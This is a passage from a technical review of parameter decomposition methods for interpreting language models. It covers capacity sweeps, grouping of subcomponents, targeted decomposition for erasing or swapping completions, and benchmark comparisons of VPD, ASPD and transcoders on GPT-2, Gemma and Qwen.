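Free ablation prevents splitting only when the pieces overlap. If the narrow cases lie in perpendicular directions, as the tokens do at the input to the embedding matrix, a decomposition with one piece per case passes every ablation test. But a 768-dimensional residual stream has at most 768 perpendicular directions, so this kind of splitting can't continue indefinitely as the number of slots grows.

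### The capacity sweep

To test the argument on the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the main run's number of slots, from 19,456 to 155,648. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs had about 6,500 to 7,000 alive subcomponents. L0 and the match to the model's output also stayed about the same, so the extra slots did not improve sparsity or accuracy.

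The transcoders behaved very differently. When their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to about 32,000, they used nearly all of the new ones.

This is good evidence that the number of slots doesn't control how finely VPD divides this model's weights. It also suggests that the advice to use at most twice as many slots as needed is cautious, since the largest run had more than 20 times as many slots as alive subcomponents by this count.

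The constant count is weaker evidence that the model has about 7,000 mechanisms, because the sweep varied the slots but not the penalties. We would expect a constant count if the model contained a fixed number of mechanisms, but also if the penalties made training settle on a particular number. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the penalties too and see whether the count stayed the same.

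Bushnaq and colleagues report that adding slots also didn't add alive subcomponents in any other model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks and the small model trained on simple stories, despite trying many settings. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to one model, though the number of alive subcomponents may still have varied between settings. All of these models are also small. A larger model might have many more rare mechanisms, and nobody has run the same sweep on one.

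The threshold also leaves out rare mechanisms. A fact that comes up once in two million tokens would appear about 6,500 times in the training run's 13.1 billion tokens, but a subcomponent used only for that fact would not count as alive.

### Two counts for one run

The run with the original number of slots is the main run. Elsewhere in the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report 9,972 alive subcomponents for this run, using a different threshold (a mean causal importance above one in a million).

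The difference in thresholds doesn't explain the gap by itself. Causal importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent whose mean causal importance is above one in a million must have a causal importance above 0 on more than one token per million. Every subcomponent that passes this threshold should also pass the one used in the sweep. The sweep's count should be at least as high, but it is about 3,000 lower.

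The paper doesn't explain this. The sweep may have ignored very small causal importances. A subcomponent with a causal importance of 0.01 on one token in 5,000 has a mean of two in a million, so it is alive by the first definition. If the sweep counted only importances above 0.1, as the researchers do when they collect example texts, it would never have counted this subcomponent as active. Or the sweep may have covered only the MLP matrices, because the transcoders replace only MLPs. In layer 1, for example, 386 of the 848 alive subcomponents belong to attention matrices.

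The comparison within the sweep is still useful if all four runs used the same definition, but the gap shows how much the number depends on that definition. Bushnaq and colleagues warn against counting how often a subcomponent is active at all, because many tiny activations mean nothing and make it hard to choose a cutoff. They prefer the plot of mean causal importances.

### Looking for split features directly

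Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subcomponents of small and large decompositions, because you can't tell from the number of subcomponents alone whether a larger decomposition splits old features or finds new ones. They treated two subcomponents as a match if the directions they write to had a cosine similarity above 0.5. If one subcomponent in the small decomposition has several matches in the large one, the larger decomposition has probably split it.

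In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the larger one, but only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. Both comparisons cover an eightfold increase in size, and the results were similar for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

The 57% figure is convincing evidence that transcoders split features. The 2.7% is harder to interpret, because subcomponents from different VPD runs don't match well. Even between runs with the same number of slots, the average best match for a write direction is only 0.48, so many subcomponents probably have no match above 0.5, let alone two. A fairer comparison would include only pieces with at least one match. The constant number of alive subcomponents is better evidence against splitting in VPD.

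### Fixing the number active in advance

In some methods, the user sets the number of active pieces. APD did this with top-k selection, and a poor choice of k could mix mechanisms together. ASPD fixes only the average number per token. For each matrix, it ranks the activations of all pieces at all tokens in a batch and keeps the highest. In the GPT-2 small run by Cao and colleagues, a batch has 8,192 tokens and the target is 32 pieces per token, so ASPD keeps 262,144 activations per matrix. A difficult token can use more than 32 pieces and an easy one fewer.

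A fixed L0 target makes different methods easier to compare, because a researcher can give them all the same L0. But if every matrix had the same target, a decomposition couldn't show that some matrices use more subcomponents than others. VPD, for example, used an average of about three subcomponents per matrix in layer 1 and about 15 in layer 3. That difference may be partly an artifact, since Bushnaq and colleagues have doubts about the layer 1 decomposition.

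Unlike VPD, ASPD also has a training term that revives dead pieces, which pushes the number of live pieces toward the number of slots. Cao and colleagues' choice of 6,144 slots per matrix therefore probably affects how fine the pieces are more than the same choice would in VPD.

A penalty leaves L0 free but is harder to set. When Cao and colleagues trained VPD for comparison, they found that its sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, so the pieces were active either too often or too rarely. For versions of VPD with an added internal training signal, they introduced an automatic adjustment to the penalty:

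1. Keep a running average of L0 during training.
2. If it is more than about 15% above the target, gradually increase the penalty.
3. If it is correspondingly far below the target, reduce the penalty three times as fast.

The penalty adjustment starts after the first 10% of training. At its fastest, it doubles the penalty in about 2,300 steps and halves it in about 770. With this adjustment, users can set L0 in VPD too.

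Cao and colleagues left this adjustment out of the standard VPD runs to stay close to the original method, and they report that adding it there didn't change their conclusions. They also used the same importance coefficient, 0.00001, for three models of very different sizes. The value in the original VPD run was 20 times higher. This coefficient is one of VPD's most sensitive settings, so their difficulty is not surprising. It shows that the published recipe isn't easy to transfer to other models, but it doesn't rule out that another coefficient would have worked.

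### Grouping subcomponents into components

The number of alive subcomponents would not equal the number of mechanisms even in a perfect decomposition, because one mechanism may need several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues group them after training, using the principle of minimum description length, which favors the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the model uses on each token. The length of the description is

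```
length  =  Σ_i  s_i × ( log2(k) + α × r_i )
```

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens on which group i is active, and r_i is the number of subcomponents in group i. A group counts as active if any of its subcomponents has a causal importance above 0.01. Identifying one of k groups takes log2(k) bits, and α × r_i stands for the length of the group's weight description.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so identifying one takes 13.3 bits. Two subcomponents are each active on 100 tokens, including 90 that they share. If they stay separate, the description has to identify a group 200 times and describe one subcomponent each time. If they merge, the group is active on 110 tokens, and the description includes two subcomponents each time:

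```
separate:  200 × (13.3 + α)
merged:    110 × (13.3 + 2α)
```

Merging saves 90 × 13.3 bits, or about 1,200, because there are fewer groups to identify. It adds 20α bits, because on 20 tokens the description includes an unneeded subcomponent. The merged description is shorter if α is below about 60.

For two equally common subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues derive the general rule that merging helps when

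```
α  <  ( c / (1 − c) ) × log2(k) / 2
```

where c is the probability that one subcomponent is active when the other is. With 10,000 groups, this gives:

| Value of α | Two subcomponents merge if they are active together more than |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 10% of the time |
| 6.6 | 50% of the time |
| 60 | 90% of the time |
| 660 | 99% of the time |

Choosing α therefore means deciding how often two subcomponents must be active together to count as one component. With α at 0, the shortest description puts everything in one group. With a very high α, only subcomponents that are almost always active together will merge. The number of components depends on a researcher's judgment about how much detail is useful, because the text and the model don't determine the right α.

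The algorithm picks which two groups to merge at random, strongly favoring the merges that shorten the description most, because always taking the best merge at each step can lead to a poor grouping overall. The best merge has about an 18% chance of being picked, and the top five together have about 63%. The algorithm continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped shortening the description.

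Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually. Individual subcomponents were enough for studying single prompts, where an attribution graph already shows which ones work together. They may not be enough for describing a whole model, since nearly 10,000 of them are a lot to explain. The groups may also be wrong in places, particularly in attention layers, where parts of one mechanism can be active at different tokens.

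### Whether there is one right decomposition

Training can find different subcomponents each time even when their number is stable. Across the five runs with different random seeds, the average best-match cosine similarity was about 0.5 for single directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents.

The last figure is lower because the cosine similarity between two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities between their read directions and between their write directions. If both directions match at 0.5, the matrices match at only 0.25. The measured similarity is still far above the 0.01 that Bushnaq and colleagues measured before training, so the subcomponents from different runs do partly match. The average doesn't show whether about a quarter of them are nearly identical between runs and the rest unrelated, or whether most are somewhat similar.

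Some disagreement between runs might be harmless. Suppose two runs find the same component, which copies a two-dimensional signal, but one run splits it into rank-one pieces along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each direction's best match has a cosine similarity of 0.71, and each piece's best match only 0.5, although the two components are identical. Grouping each run's pieces would raise the similarity to 1.

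If this were the main reason for the low scores, comparing grouped components should give much higher scores, but the average similarity rises only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either the runs really find different components, or the grouping, which the researchers didn't tune carefully, puts the wrong pieces together.

These results are evidence against the idea that VPD recovers a unique list of mechanisms from this model, but they don't rule out that such a list exists. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful, because networks have so many equivalent ways to perform the same task. They regard agreement between runs as desirable but less important than faithfulness.

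Imperfect training could also explain the low agreement between runs. The main decomposition fails under a long adversarial search, so it doesn't fully meet the conditions for mechanistic faithfulness, and the other runs may fail in different places. Researchers could test this by measuring agreement again as decompositions become more robust. Agreement should rise if imperfect training is the cause, but it could stay low if the model has many equally good decompositions.

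## Decomposing only the behaviour of interest

A full decomposition aims to find every mechanism in a model, but many uses need only a few of them. Someone who wants to remove one fact needs to find the mechanisms that produce it and have some assurance that removing them won't affect the rest of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model on a chosen subset of data might take much less compute. Christensen and Smith had already tried this on two sentences in 2025, and Vigouroux and Sharkey later designed a method for it.

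### Two sentences about athletes

Christensen and Smith's two sentences were "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". GPT-2 small correctly predicts the last word of each. They trained SPD on these sentences alone for 20,000 steps, and the resulting decomposition used 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size.

Three subcomponents in the layer 0 MLP were specific to one athlete. Two were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith returned to the original model and removed the connection between the direction each one reads from, v, and the direction it writes to, u:

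```
W_new  =  W − (ûᵀ W v̂) û v̂ᵀ
```

Here û and v̂ are u and v scaled to length 1. The number in brackets is how strongly the whole matrix connects the two directions, so the formula doesn't remove exactly the subcomponent. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), it removes 1.5 times the subcomponent that reads from and writes to (1, 1), because the other subcomponents contribute to the same connection. The test can show that the connection matters to GPT-2, but not that SPD gave the subcomponent the right size.

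Removing the "Woods" connection made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on the basketball sentence. For Bryant, removing both connections caused the largest drop. Christensen and Smith think this is because "Kobe" already suggests basketball by itself, while "Tiger" usually isn't a name. They also tested the edits on 100 short factual sentences written by GPT-5 and found unrelated facts largely unaffected.

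The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The edit had removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete, which fits earlier findings that language models store the two directions separately. An edit that erases a fact under one phrasing can therefore leave it available through another.

Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores these facts. Causal tracing, an older method that corrupts the input and restores parts of the model's activity to see which bring the answer back, had pointed to the MLPs in layers 0 to 5. They found that the model still got the basketball fact right when they switched off the entire MLP where editing that fact worked best, and concluded that the fact isn't stored there. But the model would also get it right if it stored the fact in two places, so the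 test is less conclusive than they claim.

### What two sentences leave undetermined

A decomposition trained on so little text can be right on that text and arbitrary everywhere else. Take the same 2×2 matrix and train only on the input (1, 0), for which the output is (2, 1). A single piece that writes to (2, 1) and reads from (1, k) is enough, whatever the value of k:

```
| 2  1 |     | 2  2k |     | 0  1−2k |
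| 1  2 |  =  | 1   k |  +  | 0   2−k |
```

The last matrix outputs zero on (1, 0), so removing it doesn't change the output there. The pieces add up to the original weights, and every ablation test on the training input succeeds. On the input (0, 1), however, deleting the first piece subtracts k times (2, 1) from the output, which stays at (1, 2) if k is 0 but becomes (−19, −8) if k is 10.

Vigouroux and Sharkey found the same fault when they ran SPD on the toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, using inputs where only feature 2 was present. SPD recovered the correct weights for that feature in the first matrix, but the weights for the other four features were arbitrary. Many subcomponents that were never active also had large weights for those four features, since nothing in training discouraged this.

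The partial tests that Christensen and Smith added to their training objective don't solve the problem, because they use only the same two sentences. Longer training or a stronger adversarial search on those sentences wouldn't help either, because the missing information is about other inputs.

### Training on two streams of data

Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) supplies that information without decomposing everything. It trains on target data, which a researcher wants to explain, and on non-target data drawn from the text the model originally learned from. The remainder handles whatever the model does only on non-target data. In a full decomposition a large remainder is a failure, but here it is where most of the model should end up. Each training step works as follows:

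1. Take a batch of target data and an equally large batch of non-target data.
2. On the target batch, require the output to stay the same under random and adversarial masks. The adversarial search can weaken or remove the remainder, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without it.
3. On the non-target batch, keep the remainder at full strength and weaken the subcomponents at random, down to their causal importance. Again, require the output to stay the same.
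4. Penalize causal importance on both batches, with double the coefficient on non-target data because fewer subcomponents are active there.
5. Combine the training signals from both batches and adjust the subcomponents and the causal importance network.

In the 2×2 example, let (1, 0) be the target input and (0, 1) the non-target input. The search can remove the remainder on (1, 0), so the subcomponent has to produce (2, 1) by itself. On (0, 1), weakening the subcomponent changes the output unless k is 0. Training could prevent this change by giving the subcomponent a causal importance of 1 there, but that would incur the penalty. Setting k to 0 avoids both the change and the penalty, and moves the matrix's second column into the remainder.

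The penalty on non-target data therefore keeps mechanisms that are never used on target data out of the subcomponents, since the remainder can implement them without penalty. It also shapes the subcomponents to interfere as little as possible with other text. A mechanism used on both kinds of data still becomes a subcomponent, and the causal importance network can mark it as active on both.

The published settings include neither a penalty on the size of the remainder nor VPD's frequency penalty. Without the frequency penalty, one subcomponent could more easily combine several roles.

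### Tests on toy networks

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested tPD on the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. They used inputs 5, 10 and 15 as the target, and tPD recovered exactly the three corresponding mechanisms in the input matrix. The causal importance network learned to leave these mechanisms inactive on the other 97 inputs.

A full decomposition of this matrix needs at least 100 subcomponent slots, while tPD worked with as few as five. It also converged in about 500 steps instead of about 2,500. The shorter training may reduce computation by less than a factor of five, because each tPD step processes two batches.

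On the five-feature network, tPD with feature 2 as the target found one subcomponent per matrix. In the first and last matrices, these resembled the subcomponents for that feature in a full decomposition. In the identity matrix in the middle, tPD found one subcomponent that copies only the direction of feature 2, whereas a full decomposition has two subcomponents there. With features 1, 2 and 3 as the target, tPD recovered the whole identity matrix. When a mechanism has rank above one, tPD finds only the part that the target data uses.

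### Agreement between runs and between targets

For language models, Vigouroux and Sharkey had no correct answer to compare with, so they checked whether different decompositions matched. They used the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, with two three-token prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Both are very common in Python code, and the model correctly completes them with "np" and "pd".

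Two runs with different random seeds produced closely matching subcomponents, especially in the directions they read from. Runs of the full decomposition agree much less, with an average similarity of about 0.5 for single directions. The closer agreement is encouraging, but the task is also far more constrained. The prompts share their first token, so each matrix receives only five different lists of activations from the target data. The subcomponents in both runs have to read from those same five, whatever the model's mechanisms are. The agreement shows that tPD gives a stable answer on this target, but not that the answer is right.

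They also ran tPD on each prompt separately. If it finds real mechanisms, the pieces for both prompts together should be roughly the pieces for one plus the pieces for the other. The joint run had 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them had a strong match in at least one single-prompt run:

| Subcomponents in the joint run | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched only in the "numpy" run | 18 |
| Matched only in the "pandas" run | 19 |
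| Matched in both | 32 |
| No strong match | 8 |

This test is more informative than repeating the same run because it changes the target data. Adding a second prompt could have rearranged the pieces for the first, in which case the test would have failed. Nobody has reported the same test for broad targets, where overlapping mechanisms would be harder to separate.

### A submodel for CSS

The blog post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) describes the idea of building a specialized model from only the components that a narrow task needs. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this with the CSS code in the Pile as their target, removing comments so that the decomposition wouldn't pick up mechanisms for ordinary English.

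The run used about 7% of the floating-point operations of the full decomposition, by their estimate. Their settings show where the saving comes from:

| | Full decomposition | CSS decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Sequences per step | 64 | 64 target and 64 non-target |
| Subcomponent slots | 38,912 | 6,584 |
| Weights in the causal importance network | 539 million | about 52 million |
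| Alive subcomponents | 9,972 | 1,638 |
| Active per token (L0) | 205 | 89.6 |

The CSS run processed a quarter as many tokens as the full decomposition, so the rest of the compute saving comes from using less compute per token. The subcomponents have about 18.5 million parameters, fewer than the 28.3 million weights in the original matrices. However, about 14 runs of this size would use as much compute as the full decomposition, so tPD saves compute only for someone who needs a few behaviors.

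This run needed two additions to the training objective. One is a test with every subcomponent on and the remainder off, which stops unused subcomponents from interfering with the output. The other gradually shrinks the weights of subcomponents that are never important in a batch.

To test the result, Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the model with only the 1,638 subcomponents on code from another collection and English text from Wikipedia. The KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. The submodel tended to default to "the" on English and often predicted "count" on Python.

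A KL divergence of 0.6 means that the tokens the original model expects typically become 1.8 times less likely. On CSS, the submodel is therefore a recognizable but imperfect copy of the original. Its failure on other languages is weaker evidence, because most sets of pieces that leave out the bulk of a model would fail on them too. But it does show that the 1,638 pieces are not just a compressed version of the whole model.

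Removing CSS from the full model is harder than isolating it, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents also matter for other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for those often active on CSS but rarely on the Pile in general. One helps to predict the hyphen after a CSS keyword. It is also active in some HTML and Python files, but only where they contain snippets of CSS. Another predicts units such as "px" or "%" after a number, and a third is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

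Deleting any one of these three subcomponents made the model worse at CSS and left the other languages almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that such subcomponents also carry some information about being in CSS, since indentation looks similar in many kinds of code, but they haven't traced how. Choosing subcomponents that are seldom active elsewhere also makes large side effects less likely. The researchers report the effects of deleting single subcomponents, not an edit that removes the model's ability to write CSS altogether.

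### Erasing and swapping two completions

The largest model Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed has 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the embedding, about the size of GPT-2 small. They again used the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts. Training took 30,000 steps with non-target sequences of 64 tokens. At the stated batch size of 128, that comes to about 246 million non-target tokens, or 2% of the number used in the full decomposition of the smaller model.

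The decomposition produced 248 subcomponents. Deleting each one in turn from the original model disrupted only the "np" completion in some cases, only "pd" in others, and both in the rest. Every deletion disrupted at least one completion, as expected, because pieces that affect neither belong in the remainder. Some of the subcomponents that affected both also mattered often on other text, including ones active at the start of every line.

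The researchers erased a completion by deleting the subcomponents specific to it. The model then stopped predicting "np" or "pd", while its behaviour on other text barely changed, with a KL divergence below 0.01.

They compared this with a naive decomposition trained only on the two prompts, without non-target data or a remainder. It reproduced the model's output on the prompts, but deleting any of its subcomponents severely damaged the output on other text. This result is expected from the 2×2 example when k is arbitrary, and is the clearest evidence that safe edits require the non-target data.

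The GPT-2 trial was also naive in this sense, yet its edits seemed to have few side effects. This may be partly because it checked only 100 short facts, which could miss problems that appear in over 100,000 tokens of general text. The edits also worked differently. If k is 10 in the 2×2 example, the formula that Christensen and Smith used removes only about 9% of the piece. The formula can't remove more of a connection than the original matrix contains, which limits the damage from a badly shaped piece, but in this example it would also barely affect the target.

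Vigouroux and Sharkey then tried to make the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They chose two pairs of subcomponents in the same layer. One pair, in the value matrix, copies information from the library's name to the final token. The other is in the second MLP matrix. Within each pair, they kept the directions the subcomponents read from and exchanged the directions they write to:

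```
W_new  =  W  −  u_a v_aᵀ  −  u_b v_bᵀ
             +  (b/a) u_b v_aᵀ  +  (a/b) u_a v_bᵀ
```

Here a and b are the numbers the two subcomponents read, each on its own prompt. Suppose a is 4 and b is 2. The "numpy" subcomponent originally wrote 4 times u_a. After the swap it writes 0.5 × 4 = 2 times u_b, which is what the "pandas" subcomponent originally wrote on its own prompt.

The swap worked, including when the two lines occurred in ordinary code. On most tokens of general text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, and the model still predicted "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts. Shifting the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 71% and 29% gives a divergence of 0.1, so this limit allows more noticeable changes than the limit for erasing.

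This is a harder test than deletion because training only tests whether pieces can be removed, not whether they can be rewired. The researchers also say they tried only these two pairs, which makes it less likely that they searched through many pairs until one worked.

The measurements of side effects could miss rare failures. Vigouroux and Sharkey judged single deletions by the 99th percentile of the KL divergence over more than 100,000 tokens, so about 1,000 tokens could have larger divergences than the reported value. They also tested only whether the model completes two import lines, so the results don't show that it has forgotten what numpy is or that it can no longer link the name to "np" elsewhere.

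### Starting from the full decomposition instead

A researcher who already has a full decomposition can edit one behavior without tPD. For example, in *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* (2026), a Goodfire researcher described an experiment meant to destroy the 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German while keeping its English.

The researcher first trained new scaling factors for 16 German-related subcomponents. The edit worked on German but often damaged French, Spanish and Italian too, because the training data protected only English. Based on their automatic labels, most of the 16 subcomponents seemed to respond to foreign languages in general, which could explain the damage. Only one, a value subcomponent in layer 3, had a label that mentioned German alone.

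Training the factor for this one subcomponent worked better. With about four tokens of German training text, it raised the loss on German to 10.8, the level of random guessing, and the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens for the same result. The best version of the edit reversed the subcomponent's sign. It barely affected the model's French and Spanish but still made its Italian worse. The researcher then looked at more examples and concluded that the subcomponent wasn't specific to German.

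The comparison of four tokens with 32 overstates the decomposition's advantage, as the researcher acknowledges, because training and labeling it had already used a lot of German. A more useful result is that the labels revealed a mistake in the training data. With tPD, general text in the non-target stream should discourage this kind of damage from the start, but each new behavior needs another run. The full decomposition takes far more work at first but can then be used for many edits.

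### How the target data shapes the pieces

The "numpy" and "pandas" prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition of the four-layer model, but tPD needed only 77. Much of this difference comes from merging subcomponents. If one subcomponent always reads 2 on the target data and another in the same matrix always reads 3, a single subcomponent can replace both by writing 2u₁ + 3u₂. The target data gives no reason to separate them, even if they belong to different mechanisms and behave independently on other text.

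Each matrix has five different lists of activations, so five rank-one pieces are always enough to reproduce its output on the target. The count of 77 therefore depends as much on the two prompts as on the model. Adding prompts that use one of the merged pieces without the other would separate them, but a researcher has to know or guess which prompts do this. Adding too many would also bring in mechanisms unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

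Vigouroux and Sharkey call their editing task relatively easy because it involves short memorized sequences tied to particular tokens. Removing knowledge of a subject such as biology would require target data that covers the subject in many phrasings. Any mechanism that this data never activates would end up in the remainder and so remain in the model after the edit. The same could happen to redundant mechanisms that the data does activate. A missing phrasing would be hard to notice because every test on the target data could still succeed.

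They also see tPD as a way to prepare for full decompositions of larger models. Short targeted runs would allow faster experiments, and mechanisms found this way could serve as reference points for tuning the full run. Any comparison with them would have to allow for tPD having merged mechanisms, because a correct full decomposition might contain several pieces where tPD found one.

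## Trials on pretrained models from GPT-2 to Qwen

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD, they wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast of narrated forum posts, dates the announcement to 5 May 2026. The paper, however, describes the 67-million-parameter model as small and leaves larger ones to future work.

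By September, two other teams had run VPD on models released by large companies, as a baseline for their own methods, ASPD and SWD. Both teams report scores only for single matrices or a single MLP, and both got poor results from the original version of VPD. ASPD and SWD worked on matrices from models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, but each gives up some of the four aims of parameter decomposition.

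### How ASPD works

Cao and colleagues want each piece of a weight matrix to have a clear link to a few features of the activations. ASPD builds this link into its design by having one feature for each piece and letting piece c act only when feature c is present. Enforcing the link directly would mean removing every feature in turn and measuring the effect on every piece. With 24,576 of each for one GPT-2 matrix, there would be about 604 million pairs to check at every training step.

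For a matrix with input x and output y, training works as follows:

1. Take the residual stream r at a token. An encoder turns it into one number per feature.
2. Keep the strongest features, 32 per token on average, and set the rest to zero.
3. Use a decoder to rebuild r from the features that are left.
4. Switch on the pieces that belong to these features and switch off all the others.
5. Let each active piece read from x and write its result. Add the results to get ŷ, an estimate of y.
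6. Adjust the encoder, the decoder and the pieces to reduce the errors in both r and y.

The first three steps are an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The remaining steps attach a rank-one piece to each of its features:

```
ŷ  =  Σ_c  on_c × (v_c · x) × u_c

L  =  error(ŷ, y)  +  error(r̂, r)  +  (1/32) × revival term
```

Here on_c is 1 or 0, r̂ is the rebuilt residual stream, and each error is a squared distance divided by the variance of the target. The revival term brings back pieces that have stopped firing.

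VPD's training signal for a matrix comes only from changes in the model's final predictions, so it has to pass back through every later layer. ASPD instead compares ŷ with y at the matrix itself. Cao and colleagues think this is why ASPD works better on deep models.

The design determines when a piece acts, but it doesn't guarantee that the piece reads the feature that switches it on. A feature for names could switch on a piece whose read direction v picks up something else about the token. Experiments are needed to check whether v matches the feature.

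### A transcoder as a special case

Three changes turn ASPD into a transcoder for a single matrix: the encoder receives the matrix's input, so r equals x; training no longer includes reconstructing r; and the direction the encoder uses to detect feature c is also the read direction v_c.

The formula for ŷ then describes a transcoder with encoder directions v and decoder directions u, leaving out the constant terms. If a feature's dot product with the input is 3 and is among the largest, the feature adds 3u to the output. If the dot product is −3, the feature stays off. In ASPD, a separate encoder selects which pieces are on, so a piece with a dot product of −3 can be on and add −3u to the output.

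Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method. This is true if the term covers any set of switched rank-one pieces that reproduces a matrix's output. But a transcoder doesn't qualify under the four aims, because its pieces needn't add up to the original weights and its unneeded pieces can't safely be left on.

The form of an SPD decomposition is easy to match, and guydar shows that the gated MLPs in Llama models already have it. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the input by a factor between 0 and 1, so the MLP looks like an SPD decomposition of a simpler MLP without those factors. That doesn't make each neuron a mechanism, and the evidence that the pieces are meaningful has to come from the training objective.

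### Scores on three models

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models: the first MLP matrix in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix in layer 13 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They trained every decomposition on 2 billion tokens, with 24,576 pieces for GPT-2 and 36,864 for each of the others.

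They used four measures:

- The intruder score comes from the odd-one-out test that the VPD team also used.
- Overlap measures redundancy. If one piece fires on "John", "Mary" and "Anna" and another on "John" and "Paul", they share one token out of four, for an overlap of 0.25.
- The meaning match compares each piece with the feature it affects most. These features come from a separate sparse autoencoder, trained on the matrix's output. A language model gives 1 to 3 points for similarity, and the researchers subtract the average for random pairs.
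- The editing score starts from one feature, or several, of that same autoencoder. The researchers delete the pieces that affect the chosen features most from the original weights and calculate how much of the total change falls on those features. They divide this by the result of deleting random pieces.

| Measure | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD plus local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
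| Intruder score (chance is 0.20) | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Meaning match (chance is 0) | GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
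| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Editing one feature (random is 1) | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Editing sets of features (random is 1) | GPT-2 small | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 11.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

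On the two larger models, the passages that activate a VPD subcomponent have almost nothing recognizable in common. On every model, deleting VPD subcomponents is no more precise than deleting random ones.

ASPD's lead over the transcoder is much less consistent. Its intruder score is far higher than the transcoder's on Gemma but about the same on Qwen, and its edits on Gemma are less precise. Cao and colleagues think the transcoder does badly on Gemma because that matrix's input lies inside the MLP, where there is less information than in the residual stream, so most of the transcoder's pieces hardly ever fire. But the Qwen matrix's input also lies inside a module, and the transcoder still scores 0.60 on that matrix.

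The editing ratios also make ASPD look more precise than it is. When the researchers edited a single feature in Qwen, only 5.3% of the total change fell on that feature, compared with 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD. ASPD's ratio of 6.7 is high partly because deleting random ASPD pieces gives an unusually low result, around 0.8%, compared with about 2% for the other two methods. The researchers use ratios because the raw percentages depend on how strong the deleted pieces are, which is reasonable, but ASPD's edits are barely more precise than the transcoder's.

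The intruder scores have a similar weakness. An ASPD piece fires when its autoencoder feature is present, so its intruder score mostly measures whether the autoencoder found coherent features in the residual stream, which sparse autoencoders are known to do well. The meaning match is better evidence about the weights. ASPD's meaning-match score is 0.30 on Gemma and 0.61 on Qwen, out of a maximum of 2.

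### How much the comparison counts against VPD

VPD's intruder score falls from 0.37 on GPT-2 to about 0.20 on the larger models. The drop suggests that VPD scales poorly, but the three matrices tested also differ in type and depth, so model size may not be the only cause. The team that ran the VPD baseline was also promoting a rival method, so the baseline's settings should be checked carefully.

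Using the same low importance coefficient, 0.00001, in all three trials may have hurt VPD, because the right value depends on how much the matrix affects the model's predictions. The two ablation terms each had a coefficient of 0.5. Leaving aside the frequency penalty, reducing the KL divergence by 0.02 therefore offsets the importance penalty for keeping 2,000 subcomponents fully active at each token, while reducing it by 0.0002 offsets the penalty for only 20. A single matrix in the middle of a deep model may matter very little to the final predictions, since the other matrices still work normally.

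Cao and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They repeated the VPD runs with the automatic adjustment that steers L0 toward a target, and the intruder scores were no better than before, at 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen. So a badly chosen importance coefficient is probably not the whole explanation, though they kept the other coefficients fixed.

They also repeated the intruder test while ignoring weak activity, as Bushnaq and colleagues do:

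| Causal importance above 0.1 | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD plus local loss | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

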